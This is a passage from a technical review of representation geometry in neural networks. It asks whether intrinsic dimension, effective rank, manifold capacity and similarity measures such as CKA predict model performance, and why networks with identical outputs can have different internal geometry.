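Testing two values per feature may not be enough when the features lie on a circle. Suppose the output is cos(A + B), and we test A at 0 and 180 degrees and B at 90 and 270. All four outputs are 0, so the features seem to have no effect. Testing many angles for each feature solves this. Subtracting the average effect of each A and each B then leaves the interaction, which for cos(A + B) is the entire output. In the small addition networks, a first-layer neuron's input is roughly cos A + cos B, which has no interaction between A and B, and the ReLU creates one.

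The measured interaction between two features also depends on the scale of the output. If each feature alone raises a logit from 0 to 2, and both together raise it to 4, the features don't interact in the logits. But if the model is choosing between two answers, the probability is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. Researchers should therefore state which scale they use.

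Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for interactions in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B by adding a second model to a sparse autoencoder to predict what the autoencoder misses, using single atoms and products of pairs of atoms. The second model reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent, but the products contributed only 4.5 per cent of the correction. Claflin then changed the strength of one learned "integration feature" and measured the logits of four groups of words: formal emotional, formal neutral, casual emotional and casual neutral. The interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (p = 0.027).

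This is weak evidence that features interact inside the model. Claflin chose this feature out of 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same formal–casual and emotional–neutral distinctions. The intervention also varied which words Claflin measured rather than whether two features were present together. A more direct test would switch two features on and off in all four combinations and measure the same output each time.

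### Hand work and missing steps

Addition and line breaking both require the network to combine two positions on curves into something that depends on their sum or difference. A linear map can't do this alone. The small networks use ReLUs and the line-break heads use dot products, but nobody has isolated the equivalent step in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its MLPs use the trigonometric identities. Their account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, possibly because its MLPs multiply pairs of linear readings directly. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama that narrow the search for this step.

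For line breaking, it's unclear how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, how it handles words of more than one token, and how it allows for uncertainty in its count.

This work relied heavily on human judgement. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, even for a one-layer network with a single task. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10. The period of 2 showed up when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they included 360, so they relied on later interventions to justify it. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes and patching, because they didn't yet know that the model stores the count and the line width separately. The atoms gave them a starting point, but they understood what the atoms did only after running tests on specially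 constructed text.

The wrong coordinates can also hide a simple mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication converts it into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1. Such networks had seemed to use nearly every frequency when the numbers were ordered by size, and researchers took this as a sign of a messier algorithm. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies.

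## Does the geometry predict performance?

Working out by hand how a network computes an answer takes a lot of work, and the result usually covers only one task. Calculating a single number from the activations would take much less effort. If that number predicted performance, it could help people choose between models or decide when to stop training, perhaps without a labelled test set.

"Performance" can mean accuracy on new examples of the training task, accuracy on other tasks, or next-token loss, which is low when a language model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. There are also three kinds of comparison:

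- **Across layers:** which layer of a network gives the most useful activations?
- **Across training time:** which checkpoint (saved copy) of a network is best?
- **Across models:** which of several finished networks is best?

A geometric measure may correlate with performance in one comparison but not in another. Suppose that during training, model A's measure rises from 10 to 20 while its accuracy rises from 30 to 60 per cent, and model B's measure rises from 5 to 15 while its accuracy rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Within each model, accuracy rises with the measure, but after training the more accurate model, B, has the lower measure.

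### Low dimension and generalisation

Ansuini and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate on test images. Recanatesi and colleagues also linked compressed representations to good generalisation that year. This is intuitive because a classifier needs only the information that separates the categories, and extra dimensions may contain irrelevant detail.

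Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, found that lower last-layer dimension went with better generalisation only up to a point. They trained image classifiers with common forms of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely, and every form lowered the dimension. The dimension also dropped suddenly when networks "grokked", meaning their validation accuracy jumped from random to perfect long after they had fitted the training data. But with too much regularisation, validation accuracy dropped while the dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the earlier layers extracting less information from the images.

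The best dimension also depends on the task. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compares classification with regression, in which a network predicts continuous quantities. In regression, test error was low when the outputs had about the same intrinsic dimension as the targets, and it rose when the outputs' dimension was lower. This makes sense because a network can't predict three independent quantities with outputs that vary in only two ways.

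For a classifier with C categories, the same paper states that the output dimension must lie between log₂C and C, and that networks that generalise well are at the lower limit. The lower limit can't be strict, because a network could classify the seven weekdays by giving each day a score of cos(θ − t), where θ is the input's angle on the weekday circle and t is that day's angle. The nearest day would always score highest, and all the outputs would lie on a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, well below log₂7 ≈ 2.8.

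There is also a theoretical argument that low dimension helps generalisation. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives an upper bound on generalisation error that depends on a layer's intrinsic dimension and on how strongly later layers can amplify small changes. No layers follow the final one, so its amplification factor is 1. The paper concludes that this is why final-layer dimension is often a strong predictor of performance. But the bound also depends on the diameter of the set of activations, the smoothness of the loss and the error that no model could avoid. Two models with the same dimension can differ in diameter, and either can have an error far below its bound.

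### The test in language models

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, tested the claim on 28 open models using multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. They measured the update that the last layer's MLP adds, rather than the whole activation vector. They then correlated this dimension with accuracy, first across six Llama models and then across all the models that did better than guessing:

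| Task | Six Llama models | All models above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| COLD (cause and effect) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| AG News (topics) | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| MMLU, humanities | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |
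| MMLU, other subjects | −0.44 | 0.06 |

Joshi and colleagues call the dimension a "very weak" proxy for generalisation, and say the correlation disappears in the larger group of models. It does for most tasks, but three of the correlations there are still between −0.66 and −0.81.

The Llama results are very uncertain because they include only six models. For the strongest correlation, −0.72, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.22. The results also depend heavily on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had high accuracy and an unusually low dimension. Without it, the three strongest correlations weaken from about −0.7 to between −0.41 and −0.46.

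Comparing each Llama model with its own chat or instruction-tuned version holds size and architecture fixed. Joshi and colleagues list accuracy and dimension for these pairs on nine tasks. Instruction tuning lowered the dimension of Llama 3 8B and raised its accuracy on all nine. Chat tuning raised the dimension of Llama 2 7B on all nine tasks, yet accuracy improved on six of them, so accuracy can improve without a fall in dimension.

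On the social-science questions too, a single model's dimension is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B had similar dimensions, 21.2 and 22.9, but GPT-2 XL got 23 per cent of the questions right, no better than guessing, while Mistral got 68 per cent. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 70 per cent with a dimension of only 13.6.

The pattern was more regular within a model. Joshi and colleagues used the model's final output weights to convert each layer's activations directly into answers, and found that accuracy on the MMLU questions rose most sharply just after the layer where the dimension peaked. They describe this as correlation rather than causation. The peak could help locate the layers where a model's answer is determined, but that answer may be wrong.

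### Effective rank during training

*RankMe* (2022) used a different measure and found a correlation of the opposite sign in self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels. It uses the effective rank, a linear measure, to predict how well a linear classifier will do with a model's activations. A low rank is a concern because the model may have collapsed, squeezing different images into so few directions that it loses useful distinctions. For a given training method, models with higher rank tended to have higher accuracy, both on ImageNet, which they were trained on, and on other datasets. The trend was clearest for a method called DINO.

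For another method, VICReg, the highest rank did not give the best accuracy at recognising types of car. *RankMe* therefore treats high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and warns against using it to compare models trained with different methods.

In language models, rank changes in a more complicated way during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured rank at many checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models, using the last layer's activation vector at the last token of each of 15,000 web texts. The rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, while training loss decreased almost steadily. The same rank can therefore occur at very different losses in a single training run, so rank alone can't predict next-token loss.

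Li and colleagues also correlated rank with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The correlation was negative in all six models they list, ranging from −0.62 to −0.89, which is the opposite of the vision result. But SciQ accuracy improved both while the rank was growing and while it was falling, so the correlation changes sign within each run, and its overall value depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The number of training steps would order the checkpoints by accuracy better than the rank does.

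The tiny p-values for these correlations are also misleading because they are calculated assuming that each Pythia model's checkpoints are independent, although each checkpoint is the previous one after more training. The p-values imply about 20 checkpoints per model.

An experiment in the same paper gives a more direct reason to doubt that rank determines accuracy. Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B, and SciQ accuracy barely changed, from 83.8 to 84.9 per cent. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5 per cent, slightly below guessing. Removing the top directions should change the rank substantially, so rank can change a great deal with almost no effect on this task. For example, if the eigenvalues of 2,048 directions are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, removing the first ten raises the effective rank from about 280 to about 770.

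In the later training stages of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and during training on people's preferences. It fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The fall in rank therefore accompanied better performance on one measure and worse performance on the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

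They also built a small linear model to find out what causes the later fall in rank. The rank fell only when the model had a standard classification loss, categories with unequal frequencies and fewer dimensions than categories. When the categories were equally common, the rank kept growing. So training data can change how the rank develops, which makes it harder to compare models trained on different data.

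### Comparing layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, to find which layer gave the best text embeddings. A middle layer nearly always beat the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 per cent.

Skean and colleagues then tested whether seven measures of a layer could predict its performance. One was prompt entropy, which is low when the token vectors within a single text vary along only a few directions. Another was curvature, the average angle by which the path through those vectors turns from one token to the next. Others measured how similar a text's embedding remained after random typing errors. They found that all seven were strongly related to performance across the layers of Pythia-410M.

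This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The published comparison covers one model with 24 layers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations, so the layers are not 24 independent data points. The comparison also uses distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and detects curved as well as straight relationships, but does not show whether performance rises or falls as the geometric measure increases. If performance rose and fell along a parabola that peaked halfway through the network, its ordinary correlation with layer number would be 0, but its distance correlation would be about 0.49. Layer number does not measure geometry, so any geometric measure should have to predict performance better than layer number does.

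An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and performance on MMLU from the second layer of Llama 3 8B onwards. The paper calls this strongly negative, but entropy accounts for only 18 per cent of the variance in performance.

When Skean and colleagues compared models, they found higher prompt entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, than in the ordinary Qwen 2.5. They suggest that keeping more of the context helps with reasoning. High entropy may therefore indicate better reasoning when comparing networks, even if low entropy indicates a useful layer within one network.

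The best layer also depends on the training objective. In four vision transformers, accuracy increased through the last layer. In a fifth, which learned to predict the next image patch much as a language model predicts the next token, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. A rule for choosing layers in language models would therefore fail on many vision models.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity has a firmer connection to performance, because its definition is about what a linear classifier can do. It treats the activation vectors for each category as one manifold. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied it to language models, with categories such as parts of speech. The calculation asks how many categories fit into a given number of dimensions:

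1. Take P categories and divide them at random into two groups.
2. Check whether a flat boundary can put every point of one group on one side and every point of the other group on the other.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions until only about half of all such divisions are possible, and call that number N.
4. The capacity is P/N.

If every category is a single point, the capacity is 2 points per dimension, a classic result for linear classifiers. For example, 100 points need about 50 dimensions.

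Categories that spread out need more room. Suppose each one extends very far along D directions of its own. A flat boundary can avoid cutting through a category only if it runs parallel to all D of those directions. For P categories, this uses up PD of the N dimensions. What remains is a problem with P points in N − PD dimensions, where half of all divisions are possible when P = 2(N − PD). Rearranging gives

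capacity = P/N = 1/(D + ½).

With D = 5, the capacity is 0.18, so 100 categories need about 550 dimensions instead of 50.

Which case applies depends on a category's radius, meaning its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Categories with a very small radius behave like points, those with a very large radius follow the formula above, and the rest fall in between. Correlation between the centres also lowers the capacity, because correlated centres share directions and effectively have fewer dimensions to spread into. A network can therefore raise its capacity by making categories smaller, reducing their dimension or spreading out their centres. Intrinsic dimension alone is an unreliable predictor, perhaps because a change in radius or correlation can cancel out a change in dimension.

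The derivation is a limited guide to performance because it averages over random groupings, while a real task has one particular grouping. It also covers only the points in the sample, so new inputs could still fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), by Chou, Le and colleagues, used capacity to study how networks learn. In "lazy" learning, a network behaves as though its features were random and fixed, while in "rich" learning it develops features suited to the task. As networks learned such features, their category manifolds became easier to separate. Capacity tracked the richness of learning better than conventional measures in a wide range of settings. This is good evidence that capacity reflects what a network has learned about a task, but richer learning does not necessarily mean higher test accuracy.

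### Capacity during reasoning

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* tracks capacity as a model writes out its reasoning. The main task was to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions with 31 steps each. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got 99 per cent of the final answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59 per cent when it had to answer immediately.

The researchers took activation vectors from 256 expressions at matching points in the text and labelled them by the correct answer to one of the steps. To calculate capacity, they reversed every vector labelled "false" and took the cone of all sums of positive multiples of the resulting vectors. They projected random vectors onto the cone and averaged the squared length of the projections. This average is N, the number of dimensions needed to separate the two answers, and the capacity is 2/N. If the 256 vectors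 were all perpendicular, N would be 128 and the capacity 0.016. If the vectors for "true" all pointed one way and those for "false" the opposite way, N would be 0.5 and the capacity 4.

The capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's answer, fell back, and rose again when a later step needed the answer. The second rise still occurred when the model had to write asterisks in place of the earlier answers, so preparing to write them down cannot fully explain it. A similar pattern appeared when the model judged whether applicants described in ordinary prose met a list of criteria.

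Linear probes, however, could still read a step's answer with over 90 per cent accuracy during the next two steps, when the answer's capacity was already close to the random baseline. This can happen if the answer shifts the vector slightly along one direction while much larger differences occur along the others. A trained probe can find that direction, whereas a random projection mixes it with the rest. The researchers take high probe accuracy to mean that the model retains the information, and high capacity to mean that the information is ready for use. But low capacity doesn't prove that the information is unavailable to the network, because the network's weights are also trained and a later layer may be able to read the same direction as the probe.

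The study also doesn't test whether capacity predicts success. Ministral got nearly all the logical expressions right, which left few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. The same rise and fall appeared in Qwen2.5-7B on a free-form version of the applicant task, where it got only 65 per cent of the final answers right. So the pattern seems to mark when a model works on a step, but not how well. A direct test would check whether capacity rises less before wrong answers than before right ones.

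### What a convincing test would hold fixed

Model size alone can create a correlation between dimension and accuracy. Suppose that across a set of models, size has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy and −0.8 with dimension. Dimension and accuracy will then have a correlation of −0.64 even if they are unrelated among models of the same size. Joshi and colleagues report that larger models tend to have a lower final dimension, so this could be happening in their data. Training length and training data can have the same effect. The Pythia models are useful because they differ in size but were all trained on the same data in the same order.

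Trying many measures also produces false positives. If seven independent measures have no relationship with performance, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. Trying different layers, tokens, estimators and neighbourhood sizes raises that chance further.

A convincing comparison across models would:

- keep the architecture, size, training data and number of training steps the same, and vary one thing, such as the random seed or the strength of regularisation;
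- measure every model on the same texts, at the same layer and token, with settings chosen before anyone looks at the accuracies;
- include enough models, since detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29;
- test the prediction on models that played no part in choosing the measure;
- check whether the measure improves on predictions from simpler quantities, such as validation loss.

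The simpler quantities should include the number of training steps when comparing checkpoints and the layer number when comparing layers. Repeating the test in separately trained networks would show whether the relationship between geometry and performance is more than two smooth trends in a single run.

Even a correlation that passed all these tests would not show that the geometry causes the performance. To test that, researchers could add a term to the training loss that pushes the dimension, rank or capacity up or down, then measure accuracy on new data. The networks would need to reach the same training loss, because otherwise the added term might change accuracy by making training harder.

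## Why equal performance can hide different geometry

In trained models, the correlation between geometry and accuracy varies in size and even sign across settings. One reason is that a network's outputs do not determine its internal geometry. Two networks can give the same output for every input, and therefore have the same accuracy, while their activation vectors differ in distances, angles and linear dimension.

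### Rewriting a two-layer linear network

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the activation vector h = W₁x, then multiplies h by W₂ to get the output. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the activation vector becomes Qh, but the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the network copies its input. Let Q have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The original activation vectors are the same as the inputs, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). The rewrite changes them to (2, 1), (1, 1), (−2, −1) and (−1, −1), respectively.

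| | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A to B | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Distance from A to D | 1.41 | 3.61 |
| Angle between A and B | 90° | 18° |
| Participation ratio | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Output for A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A formula that predicted accuracy from the participation ratio alone would give these two networks different accuracies and be wrong about at least one. The same Q would turn an ideal weekday circle into an ellipse nearly seven times as long as it is wide. The true intrinsic dimension stays the same, and so does the information a linear probe can read, because the probe's weights can absorb Q⁻¹. The rotations Karasan used are a special case that also preserves distances and angles.

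Changing the output while keeping the same geometry is even easier. Keeping W₁ and swapping the two rows of W₂ changes the output for A to (0, 1) without moving any activation vector.

### How much freedom networks have

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network. It shows that the activation vectors can take almost any arrangement unless something else constrains the weights. In one demonstration, a network places items correctly in a hierarchy while its activation vectors for them form the shape of an elephant.

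ReLU networks allow fewer exact rewrites, because most choices of Q would change which values the ReLU sets to zero. Even so, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, although the exact outputs could change.

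*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, September 2026) extended the theory to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The exact rewrites it covers can add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden layer. For example, a new neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero adds a coordinate to every activation vector but doesn't affect the output.

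Wider networks have more room for such changes. Theiss and colleagues studied how much the correlation between a table of similarities among a network's activation vectors and a fixed reference table could vary without changing the network's outputs. For ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations grows with width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If there are no more inputs than input dimensions, this limiting range typically runs from almost −1 to almost 1. For 100 inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit.

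These theorems describe networks that could exist, which may be very different from those that training produces. The nonlinear results also cover only one hidden layer, and there may be other ways to preserve its outputs.

### Constraints that favour one geometry

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, would distinguish the two networks in the example. The sum is 4 for the original, which is the lowest possible, and 14 for the rewritten version. Only rotations and reflections of the original also have a sum of 4.

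The original network is also less sensitive to random errors in its weights. W₂ multiplies any error in the first layer, and the activation vector multiplies any error in the second, so larger values amplify the errors more. Averaged over the four inputs, small independent errors in all the weights cause 3.5 times as much squared output error in the rewritten network as in the original. Noise in the input affects both networks equally, because it passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same in both. Their test errors are equal for the same reason.

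Braun and colleagues prove general versions of these results for linear networks. Minimising either the damage from weight noise or the squared weights fixes all the similarities between activation vectors, but the two constraints lead to different geometries unless the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Minimising the effect of input noise, or the error on a second dataset, leaves the hidden geometry largely unconstrained. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights can also determine a single geometry in nonlinear networks, but only under additional conditions. In that geometry, each feature's weight depends on its contribution to the output.

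Weight decay and small initial weights provide some of this pressure in ordinary training. Braun and colleagues suggest this may be why different networks often develop similar representations. It could also explain why a geometric measure sometimes works among models trained the same way but fails across training methods, as *RankMe* warned.

### What similarity scores measure

Researchers often compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and calculating a similarity score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table of similarities between every pair of inputs for each network, then correlates the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, subtracts the mean activation vector and uses tables of dot products, K and L:

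CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Two other common methods are Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activation vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in the two networks along which the activations correlate. The table shows their scores for the original network compared with the rewritten one.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Score |
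|---|---|---|
| RSA, using dot products | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.54 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.72 |
| Procrustes, as a cosine similarity | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.80 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shifts | 1.00 |

Only CCA gives these networks, whose outputs are identical, a perfect score. But none of the four measures uses W₂, so all of them would give a perfect score to the original network and the version with swapped outputs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that the measures also disagree about whether real networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

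Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested whether similarity scores reflect the information a network uses. They switched off groups of units and measured how much the network's performance and the accuracy of linear decoders changed. Every similarity measure they tested was more sensitive to changes in decoder accuracy than to changes in the network's performance. Procrustes and CKA did better than CCA methods on average, but their advantage was smaller when the scores were compared with changes in the network's performance.

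*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. The networks perform only some of those tasks, so they can perform equally well and still differ on these measures.

Model stitching compares networks functionally, by connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checking whether the combination still works. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports that stitching can succeed even when the networks learned different tasks from different kinds of data, or when clustered random noise replaces the early layers. Success therefore shows that the later layers can use the converted information, but not that the two networks represent the same things.

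### Variance is a poor guide to importance

PCA, RSA, CKA and the participation ratio give more weight to directions with more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a feature's variance reflects its role in the computation. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two independent features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

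The networks learned both features perfectly, even on held-out inputs. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. At least four components were needed to beat chance on the hard feature.

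The low-variance direction still controlled the output. Moving activations along it flipped the network's output for the hard feature without changing its output for the easy feature, and this required a smaller shift than flipping the output for the easy feature.

The participation ratio could easily miss a low-variance feature that the network relies on. Suppose one direction holds 50 per cent of the variance, another holds 5 per cent, and 45 more hold 1 per cent each. Deleting the 5 per cent direction lowers the participation ratio only from 3.9 to 3.5, even if the network can no longer perform half of its task.

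Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which can spread its variance over several intermediate patterns. When the researchers also counted the variance explained by all patterns of the hard feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

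The bias can reverse the ranking that RSA should give. Two networks that computed the same pair of odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. But easy features do not always dominate. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Some small networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser also slightly favoured the hard feature.

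### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred images, including a skull, by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each image by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network to reproduce the skull. It had the same layers but started from new random weights, and its picture looked identical to the original.

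Because the only input is a position in the picture, each neuron's response at every position can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. In the trained copy, the neurons formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or closed an eye, while changing weights in the copy distorted the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation "unified factored" and the copy's "fractured entangled".

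The copy might look just as orderly along different axes, so the researchers examined its principal components and changed its weights in random directions. It still looked disorganised. But they judged this mainly by eye, and Picbreeder's users may have favoured networks that produced appealing variations.

The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly three times out of three, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum, though they didn't look inside the model. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake, which could mean it had either one general mechanism or more separate ones.

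A later study, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), suggests that gradient descent can partly reproduce the evolved organisation. The researchers changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The picture passed this check for 63 per cent of weights in the evolved skull network, 86 per cent in the butterfly network and 57 per cent in the apple network. The best trained networks reached 18, 28 and 24 per cent after the researchers removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. The scores peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Networks pruned to the same size by standard methods scored zero.

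### What geometry can add to a test score

Networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training, as the two-layer example shows. Take one small step of gradient descent on input A, with learning rate η and output error e. Because A and B are perpendicular as inputs, the output for B changes by approximately

−η(h_A · h_B)e,

where h_A and h_B are the activation vectors for A and B. Their dot product is 0 in the original network and 3 in the rewritten one. Training on A therefore leaves the original's answer to B alone but changes the rewritten network's answer, although no test beforehand could have told the two apart.

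In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this idea with the Picbreeder networks. They trained each network on one region of its picture, gradually changing the target to a variation, such as an open mouth, and then back to the original. After each of 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks forgot less than the trained copies in all four tasks that used natural variations. When the variation was an X painted on one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot.

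The variations came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore repeated the test with an open mouth and a smaller nose drawn by an image-editing model. The evolved network again ended up forgetting less, but its advantage, measured by pixel error, took 26 to 67 cycles to appear. Some of the edited targets they tried also worked better than others.

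Changing the representation before the cycles began gives better evidence that it affects forgetting. For one butterfly task, an extra penalty during the initial training made the hidden activations symmetrical from left to right. This reduced later forgetting by 47 per cent on average over 20 runs, while imposing the wrong symmetry increased it. The result supports a link between forgetting and whether the representation matches the structure of the task, but it does not show that a general measure such as intrinsic dimension would predict forgetting.

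Geometry may also affect how quickly a network learns to generalise. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained an autoencoder to compress a network's activations and rewarded the network for producing activations that were easy to compress. With this method, the median run of a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99 per cent validation accuracy in about a twelfth as many steps as the median run with weight decay alone. These step counts exclude the work of training the autoencoder.

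There is a weaker case that geometry predicts how a network will perform on a different kind of data once its training is finished. If a rewrite of the network preserves its output for every input, the geometric differences it creates can't predict failures. Networks that agree only on a test set may behave differently on other data, but Braun and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, the activations on the training data carry no information about the error on a second dataset.

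Geometry can be more informative than test scores when someone trains a new classifier on a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers on labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, then tested them on data where only one of the features predicted the label. When both features had been strong predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The difference in variance between the features suggested this preference, but the original network's test scores did not, because the network had learned both features perfectly.
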